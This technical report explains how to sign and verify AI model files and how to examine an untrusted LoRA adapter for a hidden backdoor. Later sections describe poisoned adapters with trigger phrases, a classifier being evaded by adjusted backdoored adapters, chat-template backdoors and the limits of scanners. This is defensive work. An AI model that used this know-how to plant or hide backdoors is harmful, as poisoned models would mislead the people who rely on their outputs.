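The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of a model-signing program in April 2025. In June it published the program's signature format as a specification, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) states that one signature can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets in any file format.

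The signature is a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes its three layers:

- **The statement** is the manifest, a list of file paths and hashes written in a standard format called in-toto.
- **The envelope** holds the statement and the signature together, so that nobody has to keep track of two files.
- **The bundle** adds the material needed for verification, such as a public key or a chain of certificates.

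The program can hash whole files or split large ones into pieces and hash each piece. By default, it skips Git version control files because they aren't part of the model.

Signing one manifest also prevents an attack that signing each file separately would allow. Red Hat points out that users could combine individually signed files that don't belong together. An attacker could do the same on purpose, pairing the weights of version 7 with the chat template of version 4. Both files would have valid signatures, but nobody would have tested the combination.

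The specification allows several ways of signing, which differ in what the person checking has to trust:

| Method | What the verifier relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Key | A public key obtained separately | The key carries no name, and after a leak every verifier needs a new one |
| Certificate | An authority that vouches for the signer's key | The authority may certify the wrong person; a self-signed certificate has no outside authority |
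| Sigstore | The signer's account or job, the service that identified it, and Sigstore | Anyone who takes over the account or job can sign |

A bundle may contain the public key that matches its signature. A server that trusted this key would accept anybody's signature, since an attacker can put their own key in the bundle. The server has to check the signature against the key or authority its owner chose beforehand. The insurance company can keep the private key in a hardware device that signs manifests without releasing the key, an option the OpenSSF program supports.

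### Sigstore's short-lived certificates and public log

A private key that a company uses for years can leak at any time, and whoever finds it can sign malicious models in the company's name. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, replaces it with a key that the signer uses once:

1. The training job or developer logs in through an identity provider, such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and receives a token that proves the login.
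2. The signing program creates a temporary pair of keys. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to that identity for a short time.
3. The program signs the manifest and discards the private key.
4. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log, where entries can be added but not changed.
5. The bundle stores the certificate with proof that the log contains the entry.

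Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature remains usable after the certificate expires because the log entry has a timestamp, which lets a verifier see that the signer used the certificate while it was valid.

The proof of inclusion is short even for an enormous log. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes pairs of the results, and so on until one value remains. To prove that an entry is there, the log supplies only one neighbouring hash at each level, or about log₂ n hashes for n entries. For a billion entries, that is 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. The verifier combines them with the entry's own hash and should get the log's final value.

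Google (2025) recommends Sigstore as the default for models, partly because developers don't have to manage keys. Sigstore's log can reveal attacks in which different users receive different models, but somebody has to compare the entries. Google goes too far in arguing that the log rules out such attacks, because a dishonest publisher could sign two versions under one name and log both.

If an intruder steals the insurance company's identity and signs a model with it, the log will contain an entry that the company didn't expect. The guide to Sigstore's signing program, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), advises signers to watch the log for entries under their own identity. Without that monitoring, the fraudulent entry could go unnoticed for years.

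The public log also shows who signed and when, and a company may not want to publish that about a private model. The company can instead run its own Sigstore service or sign with an ordinary key. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) adds that the log doesn't record which hub distributed a file, so identical copies on two hubs have the same signature. An investigator therefore has no record of where a server got its copy, though the check on the file's bytes is just as strong.

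### How long signing and checking take

The OpenSSF program started as a Sigstore project. A copy of its documentation from April 2024, Sigstore's *Model Transparency* (2023), gives these times:

| Model | Size | Signing | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| roberta-base-11 | 8 KB | 1 s | 0.6 s |
| YOLOP | 215 MB | 1 s | 1 s |
| bertseq2seq | 2.8 GB | 1.9 s | 1.4 s |
| bert-base-uncased | 3.3 GB | 1.6 s | 1.1 s |
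| Falcon 7B | 14 GB | 2.1 s | 1.8 s |

These figures predate version 1.0 and are probably close to the best case. Checking 14 GB in 1.8 seconds means reading 7.8 GB a second, which many disks can't do.

A slower machine gives a more cautious estimate. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reports a test on a rented server whose disk could read about 131 MB a second. The table shows the median time in seconds to download a model and compute its SHA-256 hash, without checking a signature.

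| Model size | Download only | Hash during download | Hash after download |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GB | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 14 GB | 190.3 | 190.4 | 203.6 |
| 140 GB | 2,220.4 | 2,219.8 | 3,406.8 |

Hashing the larger models during the download added almost no time, because the processor could hash the data faster than it arrived. Hashing the 140 GB model afterwards took almost 20 minutes longer, because the server had only 32 GB of memory and had to read the whole model from the disk again. The 2 GB results varied by more than the time hashing added, so they are of little use for estimating it.

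Hashing the 84 MB adapter would take less than a second at the slowest rate in these tests. Hashing time is therefore no reason to skip the check for an adapter, or to run it only once. For a 140 GB model, disk speed matters more than the hash function.

### What a signature proves

Model signing is often criticized as "just a signature", which is an accurate description. A valid signature shows that a particular signer approved particular bytes, but not that the model is safe. Google's case for signing also assumes that nobody has compromised the training systems.

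The signature still rules out many possible attackers. Without it, anyone who can write to the bucket, a backup, a server's cache or a hub page could replace the adapter. The signature means an attacker also needs control of the signer or of the process that produces the files it signs, and the company can protect those two much more closely than every disk that holds a copy. If a bad model has a valid signature, investigators also know to start with the training and approval process instead of the storage.

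#### The coalition's three levels

A signature can cover statements about a model as well as its files. CoSAI distinguishes integrity claims (this model has this hash), provenance claims (this process made it from these inputs) and claims about properties, such as a test score. In each case the verifier decides whether to trust the person or program that signed the claim. CoSAI arranges the use of signatures in three levels of maturity:

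| Level | What is signed | Example for the claims adapter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic artifact integrity | The model's files, linked to a signer | The release program approved these three files |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | Also the links to the models and other files it came from | The adapter belongs to the copy of Llama with this hash |
| 3. Structured attestations, provenance and policy | Also details of training, testing and compliance that software can check against rules | This training code and this set of letters produced the adapter, which passed the privacy test |

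Level 2 is especially useful for adapters, since an adapter's configuration file may name the base model without its exact version. The levels describe how much information a publisher signs, not how well it protects its signing key, so a company at level 3 could still be easier to impersonate than one at level 1 that protects its key better.

#### Signed records of training

A signed training record would list the hashes of the base model, training data and code, along with the settings and the machine that ran the job. The hospital could compare the data's hash with that of the discharge letters its staff had reviewed. This would reveal whether the letters had been swapped after the review, but not whether someone had added poisoned examples beforehand.

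If the hospital learned that one dataset was poisoned, training records would also let it search for every model trained on that dataset instead of relying on employees' memories. This search would require authenticating datasets as well as models, as *Sentry* (2025) proposes.

Tools for recording how a training job produced a model are less developed than those for signing files. Sigstore's 2024 documentation includes a proof of concept that uses small image classifiers as examples. As of June 2025, the optional OMS field for such details was not yet supported. A compromised training machine could also sign a false record, so the record's reliability depends on the security of the system that writes it.

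### Who signs and who checks

The available counts are old and cover signed Git commits (recorded changes to a repository), a different method from OMS. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face model repositories, or 0.21 per cent. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) counted about 1,240 signed commits among 2.02 million made on Hugging Face in 2023, but only 296 of the signatures were valid. The researchers couldn't determine why the rest failed because Hugging Face didn't publish its users' keys.

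Maven Central, a registry for Java software, requires signatures, and publishers signed 97.1 per cent of its files that year. Only 72.9 per cent of the signatures were valid, and most of the failures were due to expired, missing or faulty public keys. Requiring signatures makes publishers sign their files, but many of the signatures will be useless if nobody checks them. The result also supports Sigstore's approach, which spares publishers from maintaining keys.

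There appears to be no newer count for models. The description of *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster* (2026), a talk on DevConf.CZ's June programme, claims that AI models are almost never signed and verified. This is a practitioner's impression, not a measurement, but nothing in the published evidence contradicts it.

#### Publishers and hubs

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, and marks them with a "Signed" badge. The badge shows that a signature exists, but users still have to check the files they download. IBM signs models in its Granite family. IBM's *Signature verification* describes the feature as experimental and gives the exact signer identity users should expect.

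Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets, tested a system that automatically signs each model during upload, using the uploader's account as the identity. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes it as a prototype. Publishers wouldn't have to do anything new, so considerably more models might be signed. But someone who stole an account could upload a malicious model and receive a valid signature for it, and a signature made at upload can't reveal earlier tampering.

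#### Checks by the user

NVIDIA's server software, NIM, automatically checks the files it downloads against checksums, but the user has to run the signature check. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes how to download a second copy of the model and verify that copy. This confirms that the published version is genuine but doesn't test the copy already in the server's cache, so an operator should either check the cached files or make the server load the verified directory.

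The user also downloads NVIDIA's certificate from the company's own server. If an intruder replaced the models, signatures and certificate there, a user who downloaded the certificate again each time would not notice. Users can detect such a replacement by saving one trusted copy of the certificate and investigating any unexpected change.

#### Checks by a cluster

Kubernetes runs programs in pods, which are groups of containers that start together. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that verifies a model's signature before a pod's main program starts. If verification fails, the pod doesn't start. Sigstore announced the add-on as an alpha version in 2025, and Red Hat now distributes it as part of a product.

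The add-on checks a pod only if it has a certain label when the cluster creates it. If someone forgets the label, the model goes unchecked and no error appears. The insurance company therefore needs a second rule that refuses any model server without the label.

Other tools run at admission, when the cluster decides whether to accept a pod. They can verify a container image because the pod's description can identify the image by its hash. They can't verify a model stored in a bucket because, as Kliukovkin explains, the server downloads it after the admission decision. The same applies to models fetched from Hugging Face.

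One solution is to package the model as a container image and name it by hash. Each machine then keeps a copy for later starts. In Kliukovkin's tests with a 140 GB model, this cut later starts from about 41 minutes to 12 seconds, but the first start took twice as long as a plain download. Alternatively, the program that downloads the model can verify it. Kliukovkin proposed this for KServe, a widely used system for running models on Kubernetes, but the proposal was still under review in July 2026.

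### How a check can pass and still miss tampering

#### Files outside the signature

Companies often sign the weights but not the text files around them, such as chat templates and metadata. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through these unsigned files. Signing the whole release and checking all of it before use would prevent the attack. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) counted 3,130 distinct chat templates in about 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face. The GGUF format packs the weights, tokenizer settings and template together, so hashing the entire file also covers the template. A release stored as a directory of separate files needs a manifest that covers every file.

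Signing only some of the weights leaves the rest open to undetected tampering. *BadEngram* (2026) studied models that look up information in a large memory table. Its attack changed only the weights that connect the table to the rest of the model, so verifying the table alone would have missed it. The researchers' checker covered every weight file and rejected the altered model.

NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, which applies OMS to add-ons for AI agents, also says that strict verification fails if files were added after signing. If the checker ignores certain paths, such as Git's, the server shouldn't load anything from them.

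#### A valid signature from the wrong party

Anyone with a Google account can obtain a valid Sigstore signature, so a server that checks only whether the signature is valid would accept a model signed by an attacker. The OpenSSF program therefore has the user specify the expected identity and the provider that confirmed it. The provider matters because two providers could confirm the same email address under different rules.

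The accepted signing identity should be as narrow as possible. For an automated job on GitHub, it can specify the repository, the job's instruction file and the branch. If the insurance company accepted any job in its GitHub organisation, an employee with access to an unrelated test repository could sign a release.

A genuine signature may also prove less than a user assumes. NVIDIA's catalogue contains a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 signed by NVIDIA. The signature confirms only that NVIDIA published those files. To check whether they match Meta's original, a user has to compare their hashes with Meta's, and the hashes will differ if NVIDIA has converted the model.

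#### An old version restored

A signature stays valid after the owner finds a fault in the model. Someone who can write to storage could replace version 7 of the adapter with a faulty version 5, including its original manifest and signature, and the checks on the hashes, signature and signer would all pass.

Kliukovkin proposes dealing with this by checking the model's name and, where available, its version, as well as its signer. The insurance company already names an exact version in its deployment file, and can add the manifest's hash there so that the server accepts only that release. Requiring the newest signature would be worse, because the company could not return to an older version when a new one failed.

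#### A change between checking and loading

A server may verify a file at 9:00 and load it at 9:05. Anyone who can write to the directory during those five minutes can replace the verified file. Kliukovkin notes that the gap can be much longer on Kubernetes. If only the main program in a pod restarts, the startup check doesn't run again, and the program reloads whatever is on the disk.

A read-only mount keeps the model server from changing the files, but another container in the pod may still have write access. Only the program that downloads and checks the files should be able to write to them, and it should lose that access before the server starts. CoSAI recommends verifying a model just before loading it from disk into memory.

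Hashing a file as it downloads adds almost no time, but it leaves the longest gap before loading, when the file could be altered. The company can hash the 84 MB adapter during the download and again just before loading. For a 140 GB model on a slow disk, the second check may take 20 minutes, so the operator has to rely more on keeping other programs away from the files. A loader that hashed the bytes as it copied them into memory would close the gap without a second pass.

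#### Merged and quantised models

The publisher's signature doesn't cover a merged or quantised copy, because the copy has a different hash. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that every such transformation requires new hashes and a new signature.

The person who quantises a model can sign the result, but the signature proves only who made it, and that person could have added a backdoor before signing. To show that the result came from the signed original, somebody has to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same bytes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 had usable files. None recorded all the information needed to repeat the conversion, because none described the software environment that produced the file.

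Repetition is still possible. Liu and Tsai tried it on four repositories that disclosed their other inputs. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the files in a popular four-bit format. When they added a compiler setting for rounding and, for some models, the exact recipe for each matrix, seven of eight files matched bit for bit on ordinary PC processors and five of eight on Arm processors. Fixing that compiler setting gave identical output on all the platforms they tested and increased the model's perplexity (its average uncertainty about the next token) by only 0.06 per cent.

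A check that accepts any file whose weights are close to the expected ones can miss tampering. In Liu and Tsai's tests, an attacker could alter up to about 0.2 per cent of the weights at random positions and stay within the normal variation between computers. A targeted edit to the matrix that represents tokens also passed their statistical test.

The insurance company can avoid the problem by doing its own conversions. A dedicated job verifies the signatures on the base model and adapter, merges or quantises them, and signs the output together with a record of the input hashes and software versions. The servers then check the new signature, and a second machine can repeat the job if anyone doubts the result.

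### Changes after the model is in memory

Verifying a file can't detect changes that a program makes to the loaded weights. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) demonstrated this with a malicious Python package that rewrote part of a small model in GPU memory. The model then answered the same question differently, while its checkpoint on disk remained unchanged.

Both work for Stealthium, which sells software to detect such changes, and they attacked a small model in their own laboratory. The demonstration shows that the method can work, but not that criminals use it or that Stealthium's product would catch them elsewhere. The attacker also had to run code inside the model server first, and with that access could have changed the answers directly or stolen the customers' letters.

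The most useful protections therefore apply to the server's software. The company should install packages from a list with fixed versions and hashes, and block the administrative commands that change loaded weights. If it suspects that the weights in memory have been changed, it can restore them by removing the software responsible and then restarting the server from verified files. Hashing the weights on the graphics processor might reveal changes while the model is running, but a compromised server could report a false hash.

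### When a check fails

The server should refuse to load the model if a hash differs or if it can't complete the check. Otherwise, an attacker with write access could get an altered model loaded by deleting the signature or crashing the checking program. Kliukovkin's proposal includes a mode that only issues warnings, for a limited period while operators introduce signing. This mode provides no protection, because an altered model still starts.

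If a server refuses to start when any file fails verification, an attacker can keep it from starting by damaging one file. Hospitals and insurers are usually better off with a delay than with an altered model, but they should keep a verified spare copy and be able to work without the model for a few hours.

Most mismatches will probably have innocent causes, such as an interrupted download or a colleague who edited a README. The response has to preserve the evidence until somebody knows the cause:

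1. **Stop loading.** Prevent other servers from fetching the same copy. Servers that loaded the approved version earlier can continue if there is no sign of an intruder on them.
2. **Keep the failed files.** Copy them to separate storage with the manifest, signature, file times and access logs. Don't load them to see what they do, and don't let an automatic repair overwrite them.
3. **Identify which check failed.** A wrong file hash suggests damage or editing, while an unexpected signer points to the release process. A fresh download that passes suggests that the change happened on the server or on the way there.
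4. **Restore a verified version.** Take it from locked storage or a backup and run every check on it, including the version check. If an intruder may have controlled the server, rebuild the server first.
5. **Replace credentials.** Once the intruder is shut out, cancel every key and token that could have changed the file. If the file could run code when loaded, include all the credentials on the machines that loaded it.
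6. **Recheck derived models.** Find every adapter, merged model and quantised copy made from the suspect file. Rebuild them from verified inputs, because their own signatures may be perfectly valid.

If a malicious file has a valid signature from the right signer, the company has to assume that someone has misused its signing key or approval process. It should stop accepting that signer and list everything the signer approved during the period in question. A company that uses Sigstore can get that list from the public log even if the intruder has deleted the company's own records.

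When a check fails, the file could have changed at any time since the last successful check. If the hospital checks its adapter only when the server restarts, once a month, doctors may have to review a month of patient summaries after a failure. Hashing the stored adapter every night takes less than a second and limits the review to summaries written since the previous night's check, as long as the server loads its files only from the directory where the adapter is stored.

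## Examining a model file that has no trusted signature

Suppose the insurance company buys a smaller firm and finds a claims adapter in one of its old buckets. The directory has no manifest, the person who trained the adapter has left, and nobody can say which bytes are right. An adapter from a stranger's hub page poses much the same problem, because a hash published there shows only that the download matches the page. The company has to judge the file by its contents, and it can work in this order:

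1. Copy the directory to a machine with no network connection, credentials or customer data, and record the hash of every file.
2. Refuse any format that can run code when a program loads it.
3. Read the configuration, tokenizer and template files.
4. Compare the adapter with any copy whose history somebody knows.
5. Inspect the weights for signs of a backdoor.
6. Test how the adapter behaves, still on the isolated machine.
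7. Accept the adapter, reject it or train a new one.

The early steps take little effort and can be enough to reject the directory, if it contains a Python file that nobody can explain, or to accept it, if it exactly matches a trusted backup. Inspecting weights and testing behaviour can only change the estimate of how likely a backdoor is.

### Reading the small files and comparing copies

A program can read a safetensors header without loading the weights. For a rank-16 adapter that covers all seven kinds of matrix in Llama 3.1 8B, the header should list 448 arrays, an A and a B for each of 224 matrices. The arrays' shapes should match the rank in the configuration file. The examiner then checks α and the name of the base model, and compares any chat template line by line with the one the base model's publisher supplies.

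Other copies may survive in backups, server caches, the training machine or a hub page's history. If the bytes differ, comparing A with A and B with B can mislead, because different pairs can have the same effect. For any invertible matrix M with r rows and r columns,

(BM)(M⁻¹A) = BA

The examiner should therefore compare the products, each multiplied by its own α/r. If the scaled products agree apart from rounding, the two adapters do the same thing. If they differ in only a few matrices, somebody has probably edited one of the copies, since a second training run would normally change all of them.

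### How pickle scanners work

An adapter consists of plain arrays, so its publisher doesn't need pickle, and the company loses little by refusing pickled adapters. Older full checkpoints may exist only as pickle files, and a scanner can help with those.

A pickle scanner reads the file's instructions without running them and lists the functions they would import. ModelScan compares the names with a denylist of dangerous functions. Fickling uses an allowlist and flags anything that isn't on it. PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploads, combines the two. Function names alone are often not enough to tell whether a file is malicious. For example, Python's `getattr`, which fetches part of an object by name, appears in both attacks and harmless image-recognition models.

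*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) compares scanners on the 84 malicious and 252 harmless files that Kellas and colleagues had collected. Unlike those scanners, the paper's own tool, ModelShield, loads and runs the model in a controlled environment and monitors the model's system calls.

| Tool | Malicious files detected | False alarms among harmless files |
|---|---|---|
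| ModelScan | 75 (89%) | 16 (6%) |
| PickleScan | 79 (94%) | 16 (6%) |
| ModelAudit | 82 (98%) | 91 (36%) |
| Fickling | 2 (2%) | 252 (100%) |
| ModelShield | 47 (56%) | 0 |

Fickling did badly partly because it couldn't read PyTorch's archive files. ModelShield's 56 per cent understates its performance. Of the 37 files it missed, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, and most of those only printed text. Nine needed Windows or software that the test machine lacked, four were broken, and one contained no attack. Even so, a tool that monitors a running file can detect only what the file does during the test.

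Qin and colleagues found a much higher false-alarm rate for PickleScan, which flagged 177 of 697 harmless files (25.4 per cent). Hugging Face had no valid scan result for nearly all their files. It had labelled the other 21 unsafe, but the researchers inspected them by hand and found them all harmless. These are harder cases than ordinary uploads, so the 6 per cent is probably closer to what most users would see.

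The DITTO scanner is designed to identify what a function is for. It simulates the pickle instructions, replaces risky calls with placeholders, and keeps only the steps connected with those calls. In one malicious file, this reduced 258 recorded steps to two. A language model then classifies the remaining steps by whether they are part of rebuilding a model. On 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, DITTO detected all the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of the harmless ones. The same group built the scanner and the benchmark, so these results need an independent test.

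#### Results outside the benchmark

Ali and Case also ran ModelShield on 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026, and found 41 malicious ones. PickleScan detected only 56 per cent of those and ModelScan 29 per cent, far below their benchmark results. One of the 41 gave an outsider remote control of the machine that loaded it. It had been online undetected for three days and had been downloaded 108 times. The comparison favours ModelShield, because it leaves out any malicious model that ModelShield missed.

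Attackers can test a file against public scanners before they upload it, and researchers have published many ways to evade them. Ali and Case tried 29 published variants, and none of the four conventional scanners caught them all. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that PickleScan recognised a malicious pickle under some file names but not others. The same study found that Hugging Face displays the most severe label from any of its scanners, and that some scanners flagged harmless models in the Keras format.

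A warning label is a good reason to choose another file, but weak evidence that the publisher is malicious. A clean label doesn't make a pickle file safe to load on a server. If the company needs the weights, it can open the file with PyTorch's restricted loader on a disposable machine, save the arrays as safetensors and delete the original. This removes any executable code in the file but leaves any backdoor in the weights.

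### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

Training on poisoned examples may leave a pattern in the adapter's weights. Researchers have looked for it with simple statistics and with classifiers trained on many adapters. Both approaches start from BA, the correction that the adapter adds to each matrix it adapts.

#### A single statistic

Lelle measured the typical size of the numbers in each correction:

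n = ‖BA‖ / √(d × k)

Here ‖BA‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the numbers in BA, and BA has d rows and k columns. Lelle then calculated the standard deviation of n across all the adapted matrices. A high value means training changed some matrices much more than others. The calculation takes under a second on an ordinary processor and doesn't require running the model.

The results below use AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

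| Base model | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 4 | 30 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | 4 | 19 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 3 | 3 | 0.56 |

On the smallest Llama model, the average of n perfectly separated the clean adapters from the backdoored ones, six in all, but the standard deviation did not. On the larger Qwen model, none of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70. The random numbers that training starts from affected the weights more than the poisoned examples did. Three of the larger model's adapters had backdoors that worked 96 per cent of the time on average, but their scores covered almost the same range as those of the clean adapters.

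The cut-off also depends on the rank. Lelle's cut-off for rank 16 flagged no adapters at rank 8 and every adapter at rank 32, including the clean ones. So an examiner needs several clean adapters with the same base model and rank as the suspect one to set a usable cut-off. The claims adapter belongs to an eight-billion-weight model, close in size to the one where the method failed, so the company shouldn't rely on the method.

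#### A trained classifier

A classifier can learn patterns that no single number captures. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, built one from a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters, using 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for testing. It works in three steps:

1. The program multiplies B by A for each adapted attention matrix. The products have the same shape whatever the adapter's rank.
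2. It stacks the products. An adapter for the query and value matrices of Llama 2 7B gives 64 tables of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 1.07 billion numbers.
3. A neural network slides small filters over the tables to condense them, then labels the adapter as clean or backdoored.

The training adapters teach the network which patterns go with which label. It needs no trigger phrase and never runs the language model.

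| Adapters tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attack types that the classifier had trained on | 98% to 100% |
| Other ranks, after training on rank 256 | 96% to 100% |
| A new attack type, after training on one type | 50% to 95% |
| A new attack type, after training on three types | 90% to 95% |

For someone with an unknown file, the results on new attacks matter most. When the classifier had trained on a single type of attack, its accuracy was 64 per cent or less in 11 of 12 tests, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Training on three types improved accuracy a great deal, though the researchers also changed the training method for those tests. All the attacks in those tests came from one news-classification task, so a backdoor that alters claims letters might look different.

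PEFTGuard can be evaded, although Sun and colleagues describe it as robust to evasion. They let an attacker train a copy of the classifier and adjust backdoored adapters to fool it. In one test, 65 per cent of the adjusted adapters escaped detection. Their backdoors still worked 79 per cent of the time on average, and their normal accuracy stayed at 97.1 per cent. Stronger adjustments hid every adapter but weakened the backdoors further.

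The company couldn't use PEFTGuard on the claims adapter without further work. A base model with matrices of different dimensions needs a new classifier, and the published tests cover only attention matrices, while the claims adapter also changes the feed-forward ones. In Lelle's adapters for the small Qwen model, poisoning increased the corrections to feed-forward matrices by about 2 to 3 per cent and those to attention matrices by 0.4 to 1.4 per cent, so a classifier limited to attention could miss much of the effect of poisoning.

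### Testing for triggers

A behavioural test runs the adapter and looks for phrases that change its answers more than they should. For Lelle's backdoored message classifiers, the test puts each of 21 candidate phrases in front of a set of manipulative messages and records r, the share that the adapter calls harmless. It then calculates two scores:

- the average of r over all the phrases
- the gap between the highest r and that average

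A backdoor that responds to one phrase produces a large gap between the success rate of the most effective phrase and the average across phrases, while one that responds to many phrases raises the average. For an adapter with 20 poisoned training examples, the most effective phrase succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the average was 9 per cent, a gap of 44 percentage points. The gap for a clean adapter was 2 points.

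The test's accuracy depended on which phrases were in the list. When the list included RFC citations similar to the trigger, either score separated all 30 poisoned adapters from the four clean ones, even if the list didn't contain the exact trigger. Without any RFC citations, one score detected 25 of the 30 and the other detected 26. The adapters they missed had 15 to 19 poisoned examples each, and most had weak backdoors.

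A second trigger, made of ordinary English words, was much harder to find. When the list contained nothing similar, a clean adapter had a gap of 2.9 points and three backdoored ones had gaps of 1.9, 2.5 and 3.1. The average was slightly more useful and clearly flagged two of the three backdoored adapters.

Lelle reports that the cut-offs from the small Qwen model also classified the tested adapters correctly on the larger Qwen model and on Llama 3.2 1B. This is the study's best evidence for preferring behavioural tests to weight statistics, but the false-alarm rate is almost unknown. Lelle chose each cut-off so that it flagged none of the four clean adapters, so those four can't be used to estimate the rate. A clean adapter from the second-trigger experiment had a gap of 3.1 points with the full list, which is above the cut-off of 2.5 and would be a false alarm.

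#### Why a failed search proves little

Llama 3.1 has 128,256 tokens, which can form about 2.1 quadrillion three-token phrases. Testing them all at a thousand a second would take about 67,000 years. A search can be shorter because backdoors often respond to phrases resembling the trigger, so software can keep altering the phrases that have the most effect. Lelle tried a simple search of this kind, which separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones, but hasn't yet tested it on the full set.

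Some triggers aren't phrases. Sun and colleagues' collection includes backdoors triggered by a particular sentence structure or by a biblical style. A trigger could also depend on a combination of facts, such as a certain type of claim from a certain region.

The tester also has to recognise the bad output. Lelle's adapters give one of two answers, and the tester knew which one the attacker wanted. The claims adapter, however, writes whole letters, and a backdoor might change one amount or leave out the customer's right to appeal. A tester could use the right trigger by chance and still overlook the result. Failing to find a trigger therefore shows only that the adapter behaved acceptably on the inputs someone tried and checked.

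### What a positive result means

The meaning of an alarm depends on how common bad adapters are among those tested. If p is the share of adapters that are bad, d the share of bad ones that the test detects, and f the share of good ones that it wrongly flags, the probability that a flagged adapter is bad is

P(bad | flagged) = d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

The table shows how a hypothetical test would perform on 100,000 adapters if it detected 95 per cent of bad ones and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of good ones.

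| | 1 in 1,000 is bad | 1 in 10 is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad adapters flagged | 95 | 9,500 |
| Good adapters flagged | 4,995 | 4,500 |
| Share of flagged adapters that are bad | 1.9% | 67.9% |
| Bad adapters missed | 5 | 500 |
| Share of unflagged adapters that are bad | 1 in about 19,000 | 1 in 172 |

If 1 adapter in 1,000 is bad, more than 98 per cent of the alarms are false. Reducing false alarms helps more than improving detection. If the test wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of good adapters instead of 5 per cent, the share of flagged adapters that are bad would rise from 1.9 to 16 per cent. If it caught every bad adapter but still wrongly flagged 5 per cent of good ones, the share would rise only to 2.0 per cent.

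A second test with the same error rates would raise the 1.9 per cent to 27 per cent for adapters that failed both, if the two tests' errors were independent. In Lelle's adapters for the small Qwen model, the gap and the weight statistic tended to rise together, so combining them would probably raise the figure by less.

Nobody has measured how many public adapters contain backdoors. Ali and Case counted 41 malicious models in 105,000, or about 1 in 2,600, but those models carried harmful code rather than backdoors, and the count excludes any that ModelShield missed. The examiner therefore has to estimate p from the file's history. For an adapter from an established publisher, 1 in 1,000 may be too high. For one stored in a bucket that an intruder could write to, 1 in 10 may be reasonable. At that rate, even an adapter that passes the test may carry more risk than the company wants to accept.

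### Examining the adapter or training a new one

For a small adapter, retraining from trusted data is often easier than proving the old file is clean. Lelle's adapters each took 200 training steps on 546 examples, using a single desktop machine. With the same batch size and number of passes, ten thousand claims letters would take about 3,700 steps, and each step would take longer because letters are longer than chat messages.

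Examining an adapter well can require more training than retraining it would. Even PEFTGuard's smallest experiment used 100 labelled adapters to train the classifier and 40 more to tune it. A hub that screens thousands of adapters for the same base model can reuse the classifier, but a company with one doubtful adapter would have to train 140 others to check it.

The choice can be put in terms of expected cost:

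Cost of examining = E + P(flagged) · R + P(bad and missed) · L

- E is the cost of the examination.
- R is the cost of retraining, which the company also has to pay if the test flags the adapter.
- L is the damage that a backdoored adapter would do in use.

As an invented example, suppose that examining an adapter with the test in the table costs $4,000, retraining it costs $6,000 and a missed backdoor would cost $1 million. If 1 adapter in 1,000 has a backdoor, examination costs about $4,355 on average, which is less than retraining. If 1 in 10 has one, the average rises to $9,840, including an expected loss of $5,000 from missed backdoors. That loss may be higher in practice, because no published test of an adapter like this one supports the assumed 95 per cent detection rate against an unknown attack.

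Retraining is the better choice when the company has the original examples, can check them and can start from a verified base model. Training data found in the old bucket with the adapter is just as suspect as the adapter, because anyone able to alter one could have altered the other.

Repairing the adapter is a possible compromise. Sun and colleagues tried three methods on a backdoored adapter that sorts film reviews:

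| Treatment | Attack success rate | Normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.9% |
| More training on clean examples | 9.8% | 93.9% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 0% | 64.6% |
| Mixing with the original base weights, then training on clean examples | 7.2% | 96.1% |

The insurance company couldn't measure whether the last method had worked, because it doesn't know the trigger as the researchers did. Their result looks impressive, since even an adapter without a backdoor gave the attacker's answer 4.6 per cent of the time, but they also used 5,000 clean reviews. A company with that much trusted data could train a new adapter instead and not have to worry about what remains in the old one. Li and colleagues found that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another, which is a further reason not to trust a repair against an unknown backdoor.

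The company still needs to examine the adapter if the training data no longer exists or if the adapter came from someone who won't share the data. It also needs to examine the adapter after an intrusion, even if it has already trained a replacement, to find out whether letters written with the old adapter need review, so it should keep the suspect file.

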